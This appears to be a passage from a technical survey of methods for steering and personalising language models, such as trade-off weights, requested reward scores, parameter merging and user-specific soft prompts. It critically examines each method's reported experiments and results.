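Trade-off weights are non-negative numbers that sum to one and express how much each dimension counts. To rank responses, the system multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results. Suppose an assistant has three possible answers to the ibuprofen question, which a judge has scored from 0 to 10:

| Answer | Brevity | Caution | Total, weights 0.2 and 0.8 | Total, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Total, weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
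|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 9 | 7.6 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| C | 9 | 2 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 7.6 |

Ben puts most of his weight on caution and gets answer A, while Ana puts most of hers on brevity and gets answer C. A, B and C are all on the Pareto front, because choosing an answer that scores higher on one dimension means accepting a lower score on the other. An answer that scored 5 on both would be off the front, since B scores higher on both.

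The winner changes only within a narrow range of weights, though. A wins whenever brevity has a weight below about 0.43, C wins above about 0.57, and B wins in between, so a user who moves the brevity weight from 0.1 to 0.4 sees no change. Some answers on the front can never win. Without B, the answer with two 5s would join the front, but it would still lose at every weight because either A or C would always have a total of at least 5.5.

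Researchers often compare methods by the hypervolume of their fronts. With two dimensions, this is the area of all the score pairs that at least one point on the front matches or beats, measured from a fixed reference point. From (0, 0), the three answers cover

$$2\times 9+(6-2)\times 6+(9-6)\times 2=18+24+6=48$$

Measured from (1, 1), the same answers cover an area of only 31, so two hypervolumes are comparable only if they share a reference point. Hypervolume also doesn't measure how well a model follows the weights. A model that ignored them and always gave an answer scoring 7 on both dimensions would cover 49, measured from (0, 0).

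### Turning weights into requested scores

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, kept requested scores in the prompt, as in SteerLM, but calculated them from the user's weights. Training has three steps:

1. **Score.** Reward models score every response in the training data on each dimension. The program rescales each dimension to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and writes the scores after the prompt, to one decimal place.
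2. **Fine-tune.** The model learns to produce each response from the prompt and the scores, by ordinary supervised training.
3. **Add better examples.** Few responses in the data score high on several dimensions at once. The program therefore requests the maximum on every dimension except one, with a random score on that one, for 20,000 prompts. It scores the results, keeps those that pass a high threshold on at least one dimension, and trains on them with their actual scores.

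At inference, the obvious rule is to spread the weights evenly over the range of scores, so that a weight of 0 requests the minimum and a weight of 1 the maximum. Yang and colleagues found that this linear rule gave a worse front than rules derived from an optimisation problem. In their main experiments, with $N$ dimensions and a weight $w_i$ on dimension $i$, the requested score was

$$R_i=\begin{cases}r_i^{\max} & \text{if } w_i\ge 1/N\\[2pt] r_i^{\min}+N w_i\,(r_i^{\max}-r_i^{\min}) & \text{if } w_i<1/N\end{cases}$$

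where $r_i^{\min}$ and $r_i^{\max}$ are the ends of the range, generally around −4 and 4. A second rule, which first divides the weights by the square root of the sum of their squares, did about equally well.

| Weights | Linear rule | Second rule | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 | 1.7 and 1.7 | 4 and 4 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 1.6 and −1.6 | 3.4 and −0.8 | 4 and 0.8 |
| 1 and 0 | 4 and −4 | 4 and −4 | 4 and −4 |

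The first row suggests why the linear rule does badly. When a user cares equally about two dimensions, the rule produces a request for a response that is average on both.

The last row shows a problem with all three rules. A weight of zero should mean that the user doesn't mind how a response scores on that dimension, but the rules turn it into a request for the worst available score. The paper's sample answers are consistent with this. When a user asked how to get a bank job under a fake identity, the model with all its weight on helpfulness listed the documents to fake. With all the weight on harmlessness, it repeatedly asked what the user meant. A cautious user would presumably prefer a plain refusal, or the balanced setting's answer, which described an ordinary job application.

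The experiments used Llama 2 7B on two tasks, chat and summarising Reddit posts. The baselines included five separate models, each trained by reinforcement learning for a single weighting, and Rewarded Soups, a 2023 method that averages the parameters of one model per dimension. Yang and colleagues report a better front than either. For the chat task, their method took 153 GPU hours to train, compared with 1,477 for the separate models and 623 for Rewarded Soups. As with Quark, the same models scored the outputs in training and in testing, so the fronts may partly reflect quirks of those scoring models.

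The method worked poorly when the two dimensions were positively correlated. Verbosity and complexity, whose scores had a correlation of 0.35 in the summary data, produced no clear front. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model used one score and ignored the other. This matters for user settings because the dimensions people want to separate are often correlated, as helpfulness and correctness were in HelpSteer2.

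### Directions in place of levels

Trade-off weights suit users who want more of every dimension, but some users want shorter answers. Wang and colleagues' method, Directional Preference Alignment, therefore allows negative numbers. The setting is a direction, a list of numbers whose squares sum to one, and it goes into the system prompt as text. If the first number is for helpfulness and the second is for verbosity, (0.8, 0.6) favours long helpful answers and (0.8, −0.6) favours short helpful ones.

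In each round of training, the program picks a prompt and a direction at random, and the current model writes several responses. A reward model scores each response on every dimension. Suppose one response scores 70 for helpfulness and 60 for verbosity, and another scores 60 and 30. With the direction (0.8, 0.6), the weighted totals are 92 and 66, so the program keeps the first response. With (0.8, −0.6), they are 20 and 30, so it keeps the second. The model then trains on the kept responses, with the direction in the prompt, and the next round starts from the updated model.

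Every winner is a response the model has written, so a user can't request an impossible combination by choosing a direction. But a direction doesn't set an exact amount, so Ana can't use (0.8, −0.6) to ask for exactly two sentences. It might produce two sentences for one question and two paragraphs for another. The selection step also uses a weighted total, which can jump between extremes, as in the ibuprofen example. Wang and colleagues report effective control over helpfulness and verbosity on Mistral-7B, with performance competitive with DPO.

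### Numbers or symbols

Both of these methods write numbers into the prompt. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *UC-MOA* that language models handle numbers poorly and may fail to identify the larger of 9.11 and 9.8. They replace the scores with a single symbolic token, usually one of ten, each representing a utility function.

Each utility function is a small neural network that turns a response's scores into one number, which rises whenever any score rises. Unlike a weighted total, it can be curved. A function that rises steeply over the first few points of caution and barely at all after that could rank the answer with two 5s highest, which no weighted total would do. Training pushes the ten functions to differ from one another but doesn't fit them to anyone's choices, so token 7 doesn't represent a particular kind of user.

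To label a training response, the program computes its percentile under each function and attaches the token of the function where it ranks highest. The token therefore shows what the response is relatively good at. Even a response that never ranks above the 20th percentile receives a token, although a later stage of training filters out weak responses. At inference, the program converts the user's weights into target scores with the linear rule, applies the ten functions to these scores, and selects the token whose function gives the highest value.

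Cheng and colleagues also used Llama 2 7B. They report that their method, UC-MOA, produced better Pareto fronts than Rewards-in-Context and took 11.3 GPU hours to train for the chat task, compared with 20.3 for Rewards-in-Context. In a blind test, 12 volunteers compared the two methods' answers to five prompts and preferred UC-MOA's in 46 of 60 votes.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using symbols instead of numbers, because the two methods also differ in how they label responses and, it seems, in how much new data they generate (UC-MOA's settings list 1,000 samples, while Yang and colleagues used 20,000 per round). No experiment replaced the tokens with numbers and kept everything else the same. When Cheng and colleagues kept the tokens but used linear weighted sums instead of nonlinear functions, the fronts got somewhat worse, so part of the advantage comes from the functions.

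The votes are even weaker evidence about settings. Every prompt asked for humour in words, such as an explanation of quantum computing "in a funny way", so a model could have done well without using its token. Volunteers were told the study was about which responses people find more humorous, then asked which one they preferred. With only five prompts, a couple of lucky answers could have decided the result, and the significance test treats all 60 votes as independent.

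The 9.11 example doesn't fit the criticized method very well either. It involves comparing numbers that differ in how many decimal places they have, but Yang and colleagues wrote every score to one decimal place and trained the model on what the scores meant.

### One policy for many weightings

He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, write the trade-off weights themselves in front of the prompt, as numbers, and train with reinforcement learning. They call the method Multi-Objective Control. At each step, the program draws a batch of prompts and gives each one a weighting from a fixed list, which runs from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1. The model responds and the reward models score the responses. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Quark competed with, then adjusts the model to increase

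$$c_1\sum_i w_i J_i\;-\;c_2\max\!\big(0,\ \text{MSE}(\bar R,w)-\phi\big)$$

The first term is the weighted total, with $J_i$ as PPO's objective for dimension $i$. The second is a penalty that applies when the mean squared difference (MSE) between the model's average scores $\bar R$, after rescaling, and the weights $w$ exceeds the tolerance $\phi$, set to 0.1. The coefficients $c_1$ and $c_2$ sum to one, and the program recalculates them during training so that, where possible, a single update improves both terms. An exact calculation would need a separate gradient for every objective over all the model's parameters. He and colleagues use an approximation that needs less computation, which let them train a 7-billion-parameter model on one GPU.

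The penalty gives each weighting its own target, to prevent the jumps that a weighted total can cause. In an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, He and colleagues removed one term at a time and measured control with Kendall's tau, which checks whether the scores for each pair of settings come out in the order of the weights. It is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 if equal numbers of pairs are in the right and wrong order. The full method scored 0.96, the weighted total alone 0.56, and the penalty alone 0.02. Writing the weights into the prompt and rewarding the weighted total therefore isn't enough for reliable control.

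Like the reward in controllable preference optimisation, the penalty can count against a response for being too good. The rescaling gives an average response a score of 1 and a response two standard deviations below average a 0. Taken literally, equal weights of 0.5 set a target one standard deviation below average on both dimensions, and only the first term pushes the scores higher.

In the main comparison, every method started from Llama 2 7B:

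| Method | Hypervolume, humour and helpfulness | Hypervolume, harmlessness and helpfulness | Kendall's tau, same two pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 14.18 | 10.22 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| Yang and colleagues | 6.69 | 9.26 | 0.78 and 0.91 |
| Separate model for each weighting | 6.77 | 9.05 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| Rewarded Soups | 6.10 | 8.91 | 1.00 and 0.96 |

*One Model for All* claims that its method gives better control than all the baselines, but the separate models tie with it. The separate models had only five settings to order, which is easier than ordering 11, and they needed five training runs.

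The size of the lead in hypervolume is also uncertain. On humour and helpfulness, the new method leads Rewards-in-Context by 112 percent here, but by between 2 and 21 percent in a later test with other weightings. On harmlessness and helpfulness, the lead grows from 10 percent here to between 35 and 60 percent in the later test. A change of reference point may explain some of this, since the hypervolume of Rewards-in-Context on humour and helpfulness rose from under 7 to over 16. The new method led in both tests, so it probably has the better Pareto front as measured with these reward models.

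People might not agree with these results, because He and colleagues used reward models instead of human judges. Some of their sample answers are poor. When asked how to get close to a crocodile, the model with equal weights on humour and helpfulness recommended enchantments and leather armour, as if the question were about a video game. When asked which fruits suit someone with low potassium, the model with 97 percent of the weight on helpfulness listed bananas and oranges, but also apples, berries and grapes, which contain relatively little potassium. The paper counts this as a win over the baseline, which had suggested seeing a doctor, though a user might disagree.

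These results weaken the objection to numbers in prompts. The prompts gave the weights as ordinary digits, and the average scores still followed the order of the weights without a mistake. The errors of Rewards-in-Context therefore probably come more from its training, or from its rule for requesting scores, than from an inability to read numbers.

### Between and beyond the trained settings

A user will often pick a setting that never occurred in training. It may lie between trained settings, such as a weight of 0.43 when training used 0.4 and 0.5, or outside their range.

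| Method | Does the output change steadily with the setting? | Untrained settings between trained ones | Settings outside the trained range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Mostly in the right order, with some reversals | Work, with more reversals (tau from 0.6 to 1.0) | Ordinary use already depends on them |
| Wang and colleagues | They report effective control of two dimensions | Training draws directions at random, so most have trained neighbours | Directions have no size to exceed, but some may be unlike any drawn in training |
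| Cheng and colleagues | In steps, since there are about ten tokens | None exist | None exist |
| He and colleagues | In the right order for two dimensions, less reliably for three | Work (tau of 1.0 in all eight tests) | None exist |

For the eight tests in the last row, He and colleagues drew four random groups of new weightings and tried each on both pairs of dimensions. They present the result as evidence that the model has learned a smooth range of behaviour instead of memorising 11 settings. The groups seem to have been small. The most common value below 1 for Rewards-in-Context is 0.8, which is the tau for five settings with a single reversed pair. A perfect order is easier to get with five settings than with 11.

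The original two-dimension comparison used 11 settings, which make 55 pairs, so the tau of 0.78 for Rewards-in-Context means that about six pairs came out in the wrong order. Adding a third dimension made control harder for both methods. With harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, average tau fell to 0.66 for Multi-Objective Control and 0.33 for Rewards-in-Context.

Kendall's tau measures only the order of average scores. A method can score a perfect 1 even if nearly all the change happens between two neighbouring settings. The effect of Guo and colleagues' helpfulness token was similarly uneven, with almost no change between levels 4 and 5. Individual answers can also go against the average, which matters because a user sees one answer at a time.

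He and colleagues require weights to sum to one and included both extremes in training, so every valid weighting is a mixture of trained ones and stays within the trained range. As a result, a user who finds the funniest setting too tame cannot ask for more humor.

By contrast, when the weights are equal, the main rule in Rewards-in-Context requests scores four standard deviations above average on both dimensions. If scores follow a bell curve, only about one response in 30,000 scores that high on even one dimension. In theory, requests for scores that were so rare in training are unreliable, for the reasons that Brandfonbrener and colleagues gave. But in a test with a single reward, Yang and colleagues found that higher requests led to higher scores, and they see potential for going beyond the data. The extra examples from the third training step should also help. The setting can be useful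 even if the model falls short of the requested score, as long as a higher request still leads to a higher score. The reversals suggest that it sometimes doesn't.

Neither question arises with the symbolic tokens, because a user can only get one of ten. Two people with different weights may receive the same token, and a small change in weights may switch a user to a token that produces quite different behaviour. Cheng and colleagues found little benefit from using more than ten functions. They checked whether the output matched the token in a case study of the ninth token. Responses generated with that token averaged 0.68 on its own function and 0.49 to 0.58 on the other nine. That is encouraging, but the ninth function might have given the highest average under other tokens too.

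### Combining parameters instead of inputs

Another way to set a balance is to change the model rather than its input. Rewarded Soups and a similar method from 2023, Personalized Soups, train one model per dimension and average the parameters in proportions that the user chooses. In the comparison by He and colleagues, this gave nearly perfect order but the smallest hypervolumes. Wang and colleagues object that the operator has to store a model for every dimension and compute a new mixture for every balance.

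Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, use differences between models. For each dimension, they train one model with DPO on the preference pairs and another on the same pairs with winners and losers swapped. Subtracting the second model's parameters from the first's gives a preference vector $\phi$, and the final model is

$$\theta=\theta_{\text{base}}+\eta_{\text{helpful}}\,\phi_{\text{helpful}}+\eta_{\text{harmless}}\,\phi_{\text{harmless}}$$

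The user or operator sets each $\eta$ after training. The $\eta$ values don't have to sum to one, so strengthening one dimension doesn't automatically weaken the other. Liang and colleagues report that helpfulness and harmlessness changed smoothly as they varied the settings. GPT-4o scored Llama 3.1 8B's answers 6.09 for helpfulness and 8.04 for harmlessness when both $\eta$ values were 1. The Rewarded Soups version scored 5.81 and 8.60, so neither version is better on both dimensions.

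The main attraction of combining parameters is that an operator can add a dimension without retraining the existing models or vectors. Adding humour, for example, takes one more reinforcement learning run with Rewarded Soups, or two more DPO runs with preference vectors. However, the new model or vector may change the other qualities.

If a method puts the setting in the input, adding a dimension such as humour requires retraining the shared model. For Rewards-in-Context, all the training data must be scored for humour and the fine-tuning repeated, and its first stage alone took 54 GPU hours with two dimensions. The token method also needs new utility functions and new labels. Multi-Objective Control needs another round of reinforcement learning over a larger set of weightings. If weights vary in steps of 0.1, there are 11 weightings for two dimensions, 66 for three and 286 for four, though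 a sample of them might be enough for training.

Once the model is in use, the advantage shifts to putting the setting in the input, because all users can then share one model, as they do with soft prompts. Combining parameters produces a separate full-sized model for each balance. Liang and colleagues point out that merging takes only seconds and needs no GPU, but the server still has to load the result. An operator can manage this with five fixed balances, but not if a million users each choose their own.

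## Soft prompts learned from individual users, 2023 to 2026

A user can set a caution token only if a developer has thought of caution, collected scores for it and trained the token. From 2023 onwards, several groups stopped naming the dimensions in advance. They instead look for a small set of numbers that accounts for what each person chose, wrote or answered. These numbers can cover preferences that no developer listed, but it is hard to tell what they represent.

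### Placing people by their opinions

Li, Peris and colleagues (2023), in *On the steerability of large language models toward data-driven personas*, worked with opinion polls. Their data contain answers from 18,339 members of a US survey panel to 1,476 multiple-choice questions, though no one answered them all. The method begins with collaborative filtering, the technique that recommends films by comparing one viewer's ratings with other people's. Each person $i$ gets a vector $u_i$ of 16 numbers, and each question $j$ gets a vector $q_j$ of the same length. The program turns every answer into a number $r_{ij}$ from 0 to 1 (for example, "worry a lot" is 0, "worry a little" is 0.5 and "not worry at all" is 1). It then adjusts all the vectors to minimise

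$$\sum_{(i,j)}\big(u_i\cdot q_j-r_{ij}\big)^2$$

over the answers that people gave. People with similar opinions end up close together, although the program never sees anyone's age, party or race. A persona, in this paper, is a position in that space. It can belong to one person or be the average of a cluster.

A small network then translates a person's 16 numbers into a prefix for a frozen language model. One network serves everybody, so people who are close together get similar prefixes. The test was to predict answers that the training had not used. These are the results for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters:

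| What the model receives besides the question | Answers predicted correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.5 |
| Thirteen demographic traits, in words | 31.9 |
| The person's answers to five related questions, in words | 39.3 |
| The average vector of the person's racial group | 53.3 |
| The average vector of the person's political party | 55.6 |
| The average vector of the person's opinion cluster (one of six) | 55.8 |
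| The person's own vector | 61.8 |

The paper mainly compares the last row with the first three, but those three rows come from a model that was not trained on the survey. The average vector for a racial group carries little information about any one member, yet it still reaches 53.3 percent, so most of the improvement seems to come from learning how panel members answer in general. The person's own vector adds about six points to the party average, and only that gain deserves to be called personalisation. Three other models showed a similar pattern. A single vector at the input did nearly as well as a prefix at every layer, reaching 59.4 percent on GPT-J.

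For a new person, the program keeps the question vectors and the network as they are and fits only the 16 numbers. GPT-J then predicted 41.4 percent of answers correctly with one answer to fit, 52.2 percent with ten, 55.1 percent with 20 and 58.8 percent with 100. So a new person has to answer about 20 questions before their own vector does as well as their party's average. One answer can't determine 16 numbers, and nothing in the formula above pulls a poorly determined vector towards the average.

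### Shared components and the P-DPO loss

Personalized-RLHF (P-RLHF), the 2024 method of Li, Zhou and colleagues, builds in a link to the average user and learns from preference pairs. Each user has an identifier, which selects a soft prompt. In one version, that prompt is the generic user embedding plus a personal offset, $P_u=P_0+O_u$. A user with little data stays near $P_0$ if the offset starts small. In the other version, every user's prompt is a weighted sum of $K$ shared components:

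$$P_u=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{u,k}\,V_k$$

Each component $V_k$ is a whole soft prompt, and the system stores only the weights $w_{u,k}$ for user $u$. The generic user embedding has its own weights on the same components.

Suppose there are ten components, each with ten vectors of width 4,096. All users share the components, which take $10\times10\times4{,}096=409{,}600$ numbers, and each user adds ten weights. At two bytes per number, storage for a million users comes to about 21 megabytes, compared with 82 gigabytes if each user had a separate soft prompt. However, every user's prompt has to be a mixture of the same ten components, so the method can't represent Ben's caution about medicines if no mixture captures it.

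If a user has also described themselves in words, the description follows the learned vectors in the input. The language model trains along with the vectors through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds the product of two thin, trainable matrices to a weight matrix.

The training loss, P-DPO, uses each preference pair twice:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\alpha\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[g(x,u,y_w)-g(x,u,y_l)]\big)+(1-\alpha)\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[g(x,u_0,y_w)-g(x,u_0,y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

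As before, $g$ is a response's gain in log-probability over the reference model, which here receives neither the user's vectors nor any written description. The first, user-specific term is the DPO loss with the user's own soft prompt in the input. For the second, user-agnostic term, the program replaces the identifier with $u_0$, which selects the generic user embedding, and keeps any written description.

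In the first term, Ana's and Ben's opposite choices about ibuprofen don't conflict, because each trains a different soft prompt. They still conflict in the second term, where both train the generic user embedding. That embedding therefore learns what users have in common and, where they disagree, what the majority wants.

The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the relative weight of the two terms in training. At $\alpha=0$, only the generic embedding is trained, and the result is close to ordinary DPO. At $\alpha=1$, training focuses entirely on known users and doesn't prepare the model for new ones. Li, Zhou and colleagues mostly used 0.5.

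### Three tests of P-RLHF

The first test used simulated preferences, so the right answer was known. Li, Zhou and colleagues took the ten most active annotators from a dataset of Reddit summaries and replaced their choices. Seven now always preferred the longer of two summaries and three always preferred the shorter. The training set had 23,299 comparisons, or over 2,000 per annotator. The table gives the percentage of new pairs that each model ranked as the annotator would:

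| Model | Annotators who prefer longer | Annotators who prefer shorter | Unseen annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 74.8 | 25.1 | 55.4 |
| Personal offsets, ten vectors | 89.3 | 94.4 | 55.3 |
| Personal offsets, one vector | 85.9 | 94.2 | 54.9 |
| Personal offsets, $\alpha=1$ | 92.4 | 95.2 | 54.9 |
| Five shared components | 89.2 | 94.8 | 54.6 |
| Two shared components | 82.3 | 51.2 | 55.0 |

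The vectors clearly captured each annotator's preference, and one vector was almost enough. The generic user embedding, which is meant for unseen annotators, did about as well on them as ordinary DPO. With $\alpha=1$, the final score on unseen annotators was similar, but the score fluctuated wildly during training, so stopping at the wrong moment could produce a poor generic embedding.

The poor score with two components is odd because the data contained only two preferences, so one component for each group should have been enough. Li, Zhou and colleagues attribute the score to a lack of flexibility. It seems more likely that training failed to find the good solution, since accuracy also rose slowly and results varied widely among the three annotators in the minority. If so, a developer may need more components than there are kinds of user.

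When the model wrote its own summaries, it produced only empty ones for the three annotators who preferred shorter text. Li, Zhou and colleagues consider this ideal behaviour, because someone who always prefers the shorter text would give an empty one the highest reward. That is correct for simulated annotators. But if Ana happened to pick the shorter answer every time, the same training could make her answers much shorter than she wants, because nothing in the loss sets a minimum length.

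The second test used six simulated users, each with one preference that GPT-4 applied consistently, such as for answers a schoolchild could follow or answers only a specialist could. GPT-4 also judged the results on 50 instructions. The personalised model beat ordinary DPO in 91 percent of comparisons on average. It also won 70 percent of comparisons against the starting model with the user's true preference written in the prompt. The 70 percent figure is impressive, but the prompted model had no preference training, so part of the gap may come from the training rather than the vectors. Each simulated user supplied more than 8,000 comparisons, far more than any real person would.

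Only the third test used data from real people. It drew on PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 participants and various language models, and the training set had 6,431 comparisons. GPT-4o simulated each user from a prompt containing the person's profile and earlier feedback, and judged 76 responses for 20 users. The personalised models beat ordinary DPO, which was also given the users' descriptions, 62 to 66 percent of the time. The versions with ten shared components, a hundred components and personal offsets differed by only three responses out of 76, which is too small a difference to rank them.

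Ties counted as a win for both sides, so 50 percent is the wrong benchmark. If a third of the comparisons were ties and the rest split evenly, each model would score 67 percent. It is better to compare the models against a common opponent, the responses that participants had originally chosen. Ordinary DPO won 42 percent of those comparisons and the personalised models won about 61 percent, so there was probably some improvement, at least as judged by GPT-4o.

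It is less clear that the users' own vectors caused it. Ten of the 20 users were unseen, so they had only the generic user embedding and their written description. The results pool them with the ten who had their own vectors. A version without written descriptions won 51 percent of the 76 comparisons and 65 percent of 256 comparisons from 70 users, which suggests how much these figures depend on the sample.

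### Computing the vectors from a user's history

P-RLHF has no personal vector for someone who arrives after training. A history encoder avoids this problem by converting what a user has written or chosen into vectors, so a new user needs some history but no training run. *User-LLM* (2024) encodes a user's past actions and feeds the result to the language model through cross-attention, in which the model's layers attend to vectors outside the input. It reports answers up to 78 times faster than when the history is written out as text. *PERSOMA* (2024) instead condenses past interactions into a soft prompt.

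Persona-Plug, another method from 2024, makes the vector depend on the question. As *CARD* (2026) describes it, the method works in four steps:

1. An encoder turns each item in the user's history into a vector.
2. A second encoder does the same for the current question.
3. The program combines the history vectors into one personal embedding.
4. A small network converts that embedding to the width of the language model's input, and the program places it in front of the text, together with a trained instruction vector that all users share.

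The language model stays frozen. According to *Personality Latents* (2026), the weights in the third step depend on the question, so the user's vector changes with each one. If Ana's history is half recipes and half tax questions, her vector for a new tax question can draw mainly on the tax half. *ComMer* (2025) objects that the system can't compute such a vector in advance, which increases computation and storage. It also argues that Persona-Plug's embedding is too small to hold many documents without interference. *ComMer* instead takes a plain average of the encoded documents, so Ana's vector is the same for every question and the recipes affect her tax answers.

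*Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* (2026) presents a more readable variant. The method first turns the user's history into a short text description of the user, then encodes that description and the question together as a prefix. The user could read the description but not the prefix.

### LatentPersonal

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs*, reduced what the encoder has to produce to a handful of numbers. In their method, LatentPersonal, a frozen language model reads each of the user's past exchanges, and the program averages its internal vectors over the words and then over the exchanges. A small network turns the average into a short list of numbers, $z_u$. The prompt-tuning version uses them to scale a shared soft prompt with vectors $p_1$ to $p_m$:

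$$p_k^{(u)}=z_{u,k}\,p_k\qquad\text{for each position }k$$

If Ana's numbers are 1.5 and 0.2 and Ben's are 0.3 and 1.1, Ana's input has a long first vector and a short second one, and Ben's has the reverse. This scaling is a restricted case of shared components, in which component $k$ has $p_k$ in position $k$ and zeros everywhere else. With ten vectors, the shared part is a tenth the size of P-RLHF's, and each user again adds ten numbers. But a user's number can only change a vector's length or reverse its direction.

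The main version of LatentPersonal applies the same idea to LoRA. The trained change to a weight matrix becomes $B\,\text{diag}(z_u)\,A$, where all users share the thin matrices $A$ and $B$. The user's 16 numbers, $z_u$, set the strength of 16 separate changes and are the same in every adapted layer. Each user therefore gets slightly different weights, so strictly this is no longer conditioning through the input.

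Training imitates the arrival of a new user. The program picks a training user, gives the encoder between one and 16 of that person's exchanges, and measures the model's loss on four others. To this it adds a penalty for information:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{held-out}}(z_u)+\kappa\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z_u\mid\text{exchanges})\,\big\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

Here $q$ is the encoder's output, a bell curve for each number, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far it differs from a standard bell curve shared by all users. With $\kappa$ at 0.01, the encoder should keep details of an exchange only if they help with the user's other exchanges. Without the penalty, the LoRA version's scores fell sharply.

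Chen and colleagues tested both versions with Llama 3.1 8B on HiCUPID, a benchmark for personal assistants. Each cell gives the ROUGE-1 score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer from 0 to 1, followed by GPT-4.1 mini's rating from 1 to 10 of how well the content suits the user.

| Method | 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples written in the prompt | 0.17 / 3.85 | 0.17 / 4.25 | 0.18 / 4.64 | 0.19 / 5.52 |
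| Persona-Plug | 0.30 / 5.15 | 0.31 / 5.37 | 0.33 / 5.63 | 0.33 / 5.95 |
| Ordinary prompt tuning | 0.32 / 5.54 | 0.35 / 5.76 | 0.34 / 6.00 | 0.38 / 6.05 |
| LatentPersonal, prompt-tuning version | 0.37 / 5.76 | 0.37 / 5.85 | 0.37 / 5.86 | 0.37 / 5.94 |
| LatentPersonal, LoRA version | 0.42 / 5.95 | 0.42 / 5.92 | 0.42 / 5.94 | 0.42 / 6.24 |

The prompt-tuning version does better than ordinary prompt tuning with one example, but the advantage is gone by eight examples. It does worse than the LoRA version throughout. The gap between the two versions is widest in a third measure, the judge's score for tone, format and level of detail. Between one example and eight, the prompt-tuning version's score fell from 5.76 to 5.42, while the LoRA version's rose from 6.33 to 6.61. This is surprising, since tone and format are what a soft prompt might be expected to control best. The limit on turning the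 vectors may be part of the reason.

Adding examples also made surprisingly little difference to the prompt-tuning version, whose output shared about as many words with the reference after eight examples as after one. Either one exchange gives the encoder nearly all the information it can use, or most of the score doesn't depend on the individual user.

The results were different on PRISM, which has real participants. The LoRA version's content score was 4.28 with one example, barely above the untrained model's 4.18, and rose to 5.30 with four examples and 6.12 with 16. Word overlap stayed close to 0.31 throughout, so the evidence for improvement on PRISM comes from the AI judge.

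Llama got a higher content score when 16 examples were written into the prompt than it did with LatentPersonal on all three datasets that Chen and colleagues tested with that number, including PersonaMem (7.32 versus 6.64). With Qwen2.5 7B, LatentPersonal was level or slightly ahead. The case for the vectors is therefore strongest when a user has given very few examples or an operator needs to keep prompts short.

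### What the vectors capture

A better score doesn't show that a vector describes its user. Chen and colleagues tested this on the LoRA version by leaving the questions alone and changing whose numbers the model received:

| Numbers supplied | Word overlap, 1 and 8 examples | Content score, 1 and 8 examples |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 0.42 and 0.42 | 5.95 and 6.24 |
| Another user's | 0.34 and 0.31 | 5.48 and 5.42 |
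| The average over training users | 0.38 and 0.39 | 5.64 and 5.63 |
| None (a LoRA trained on everyone) | 0.37 | 5.38 |

The untrained model scored 0.16 and 3.57. A LoRA with no information about the user therefore accounts for about three quarters of the improvement in content score with one example. This fits the survey results, where most of the gain also came from training on people in general.

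The remainder does seem to be personal. Another user's numbers did worse than the average, and word overlap fell further when the encoder had seen more of the other user's exchanges. That would be hard to explain if the numbers held nothing specific to a user. The content scores are less certain. With one example, the user's own numbers scored 0.31 higher than the average, but the 95 percent confidence interval around the higher score is plus or minus 0.41. Comparing the two conditions user by user might be more precise, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

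In another of the paper's experiments, setting all of a user's numbers to zero brought the scores down to those of the untrained model. In this design, zeros also switch off everything the shared matrices learned from the whole population, so the result gives only limited support to Chen and colleagues' interpretation that the drop came from removing the user's signal.

The swap doesn't show what kind of personal information the numbers carry, either. The encoder averages over whole exchanges, including the questions, so $z_u$ could easily reflect the subjects a person asks about. If Ana's test questions resemble her earlier ones, knowing her subjects would help, and Ben's numbers would do harm because he asks about other things. A more precise test would swap numbers between two people who ask about the same subjects but want different answers. The information penalty should remove some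 details about subjects, but only those that don't help with the user's other exchanges.

The learned representations may not capture much detail about a user. When Chen and colleagues reduced the LoRA version from 16 numbers to four, it did about as well, and 64 numbers brought no consistent gain. Four numbers are enough to represent a rough type of user, but probably not to describe one person in detail.

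Group membership shows most clearly in the opinion vectors. When Li, Peris and colleagues sorted people into six clusters, two leaned Republican and four leaned Democratic. Postgraduates were the majority in two clusters, and Black and Hispanic respondents made up the largest part of another. In one cluster, 88 percent said the Democratic Party represented people like them "not at all well", compared with 18 percent of the whole panel. But every cluster mixed demographic groups, and a person's cluster predicted their answers only 0.1 to 1.4 points better than their party did. The individual vectors predicted answers much better than either, so they hold more information than party membership.

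In P-RLHF's summary experiment, the vectors must encode a preference about length, because annotators differed in nothing else that the training rewarded. In the PRISM experiment, Li, Zhou and colleagues show only a better score, so the vectors might encode tone, politics, subject or the habits of a particular kind of participant. The survey *Personalization of Large Language Models* (2024) likewise cites better performance for Persona-Plug than for methods that retrieve items from the user's history, which leaves open what the embedding contains.

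*Personality Latents* optimises one vector per person through frozen language models. Each model has its own adapter, so several models can share the vector. The paper evaluates the result on personality rather than on preferred answers. However, a person's writing may show how they express themselves without showing what they like to read. Someone who writes short, blunt messages might still want careful replies.

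A model can also infer preferences from a user's history and express them as named dimensions. *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) defines 90 dimensions, from agreeableness to interest in parenting, and marks each user as positive, negative or neutral on each one. One version of the paper's model predicts these marks from the user's history and then conditions its response on them. A user could read and correct such a profile, which they can't do with a soft prompt.

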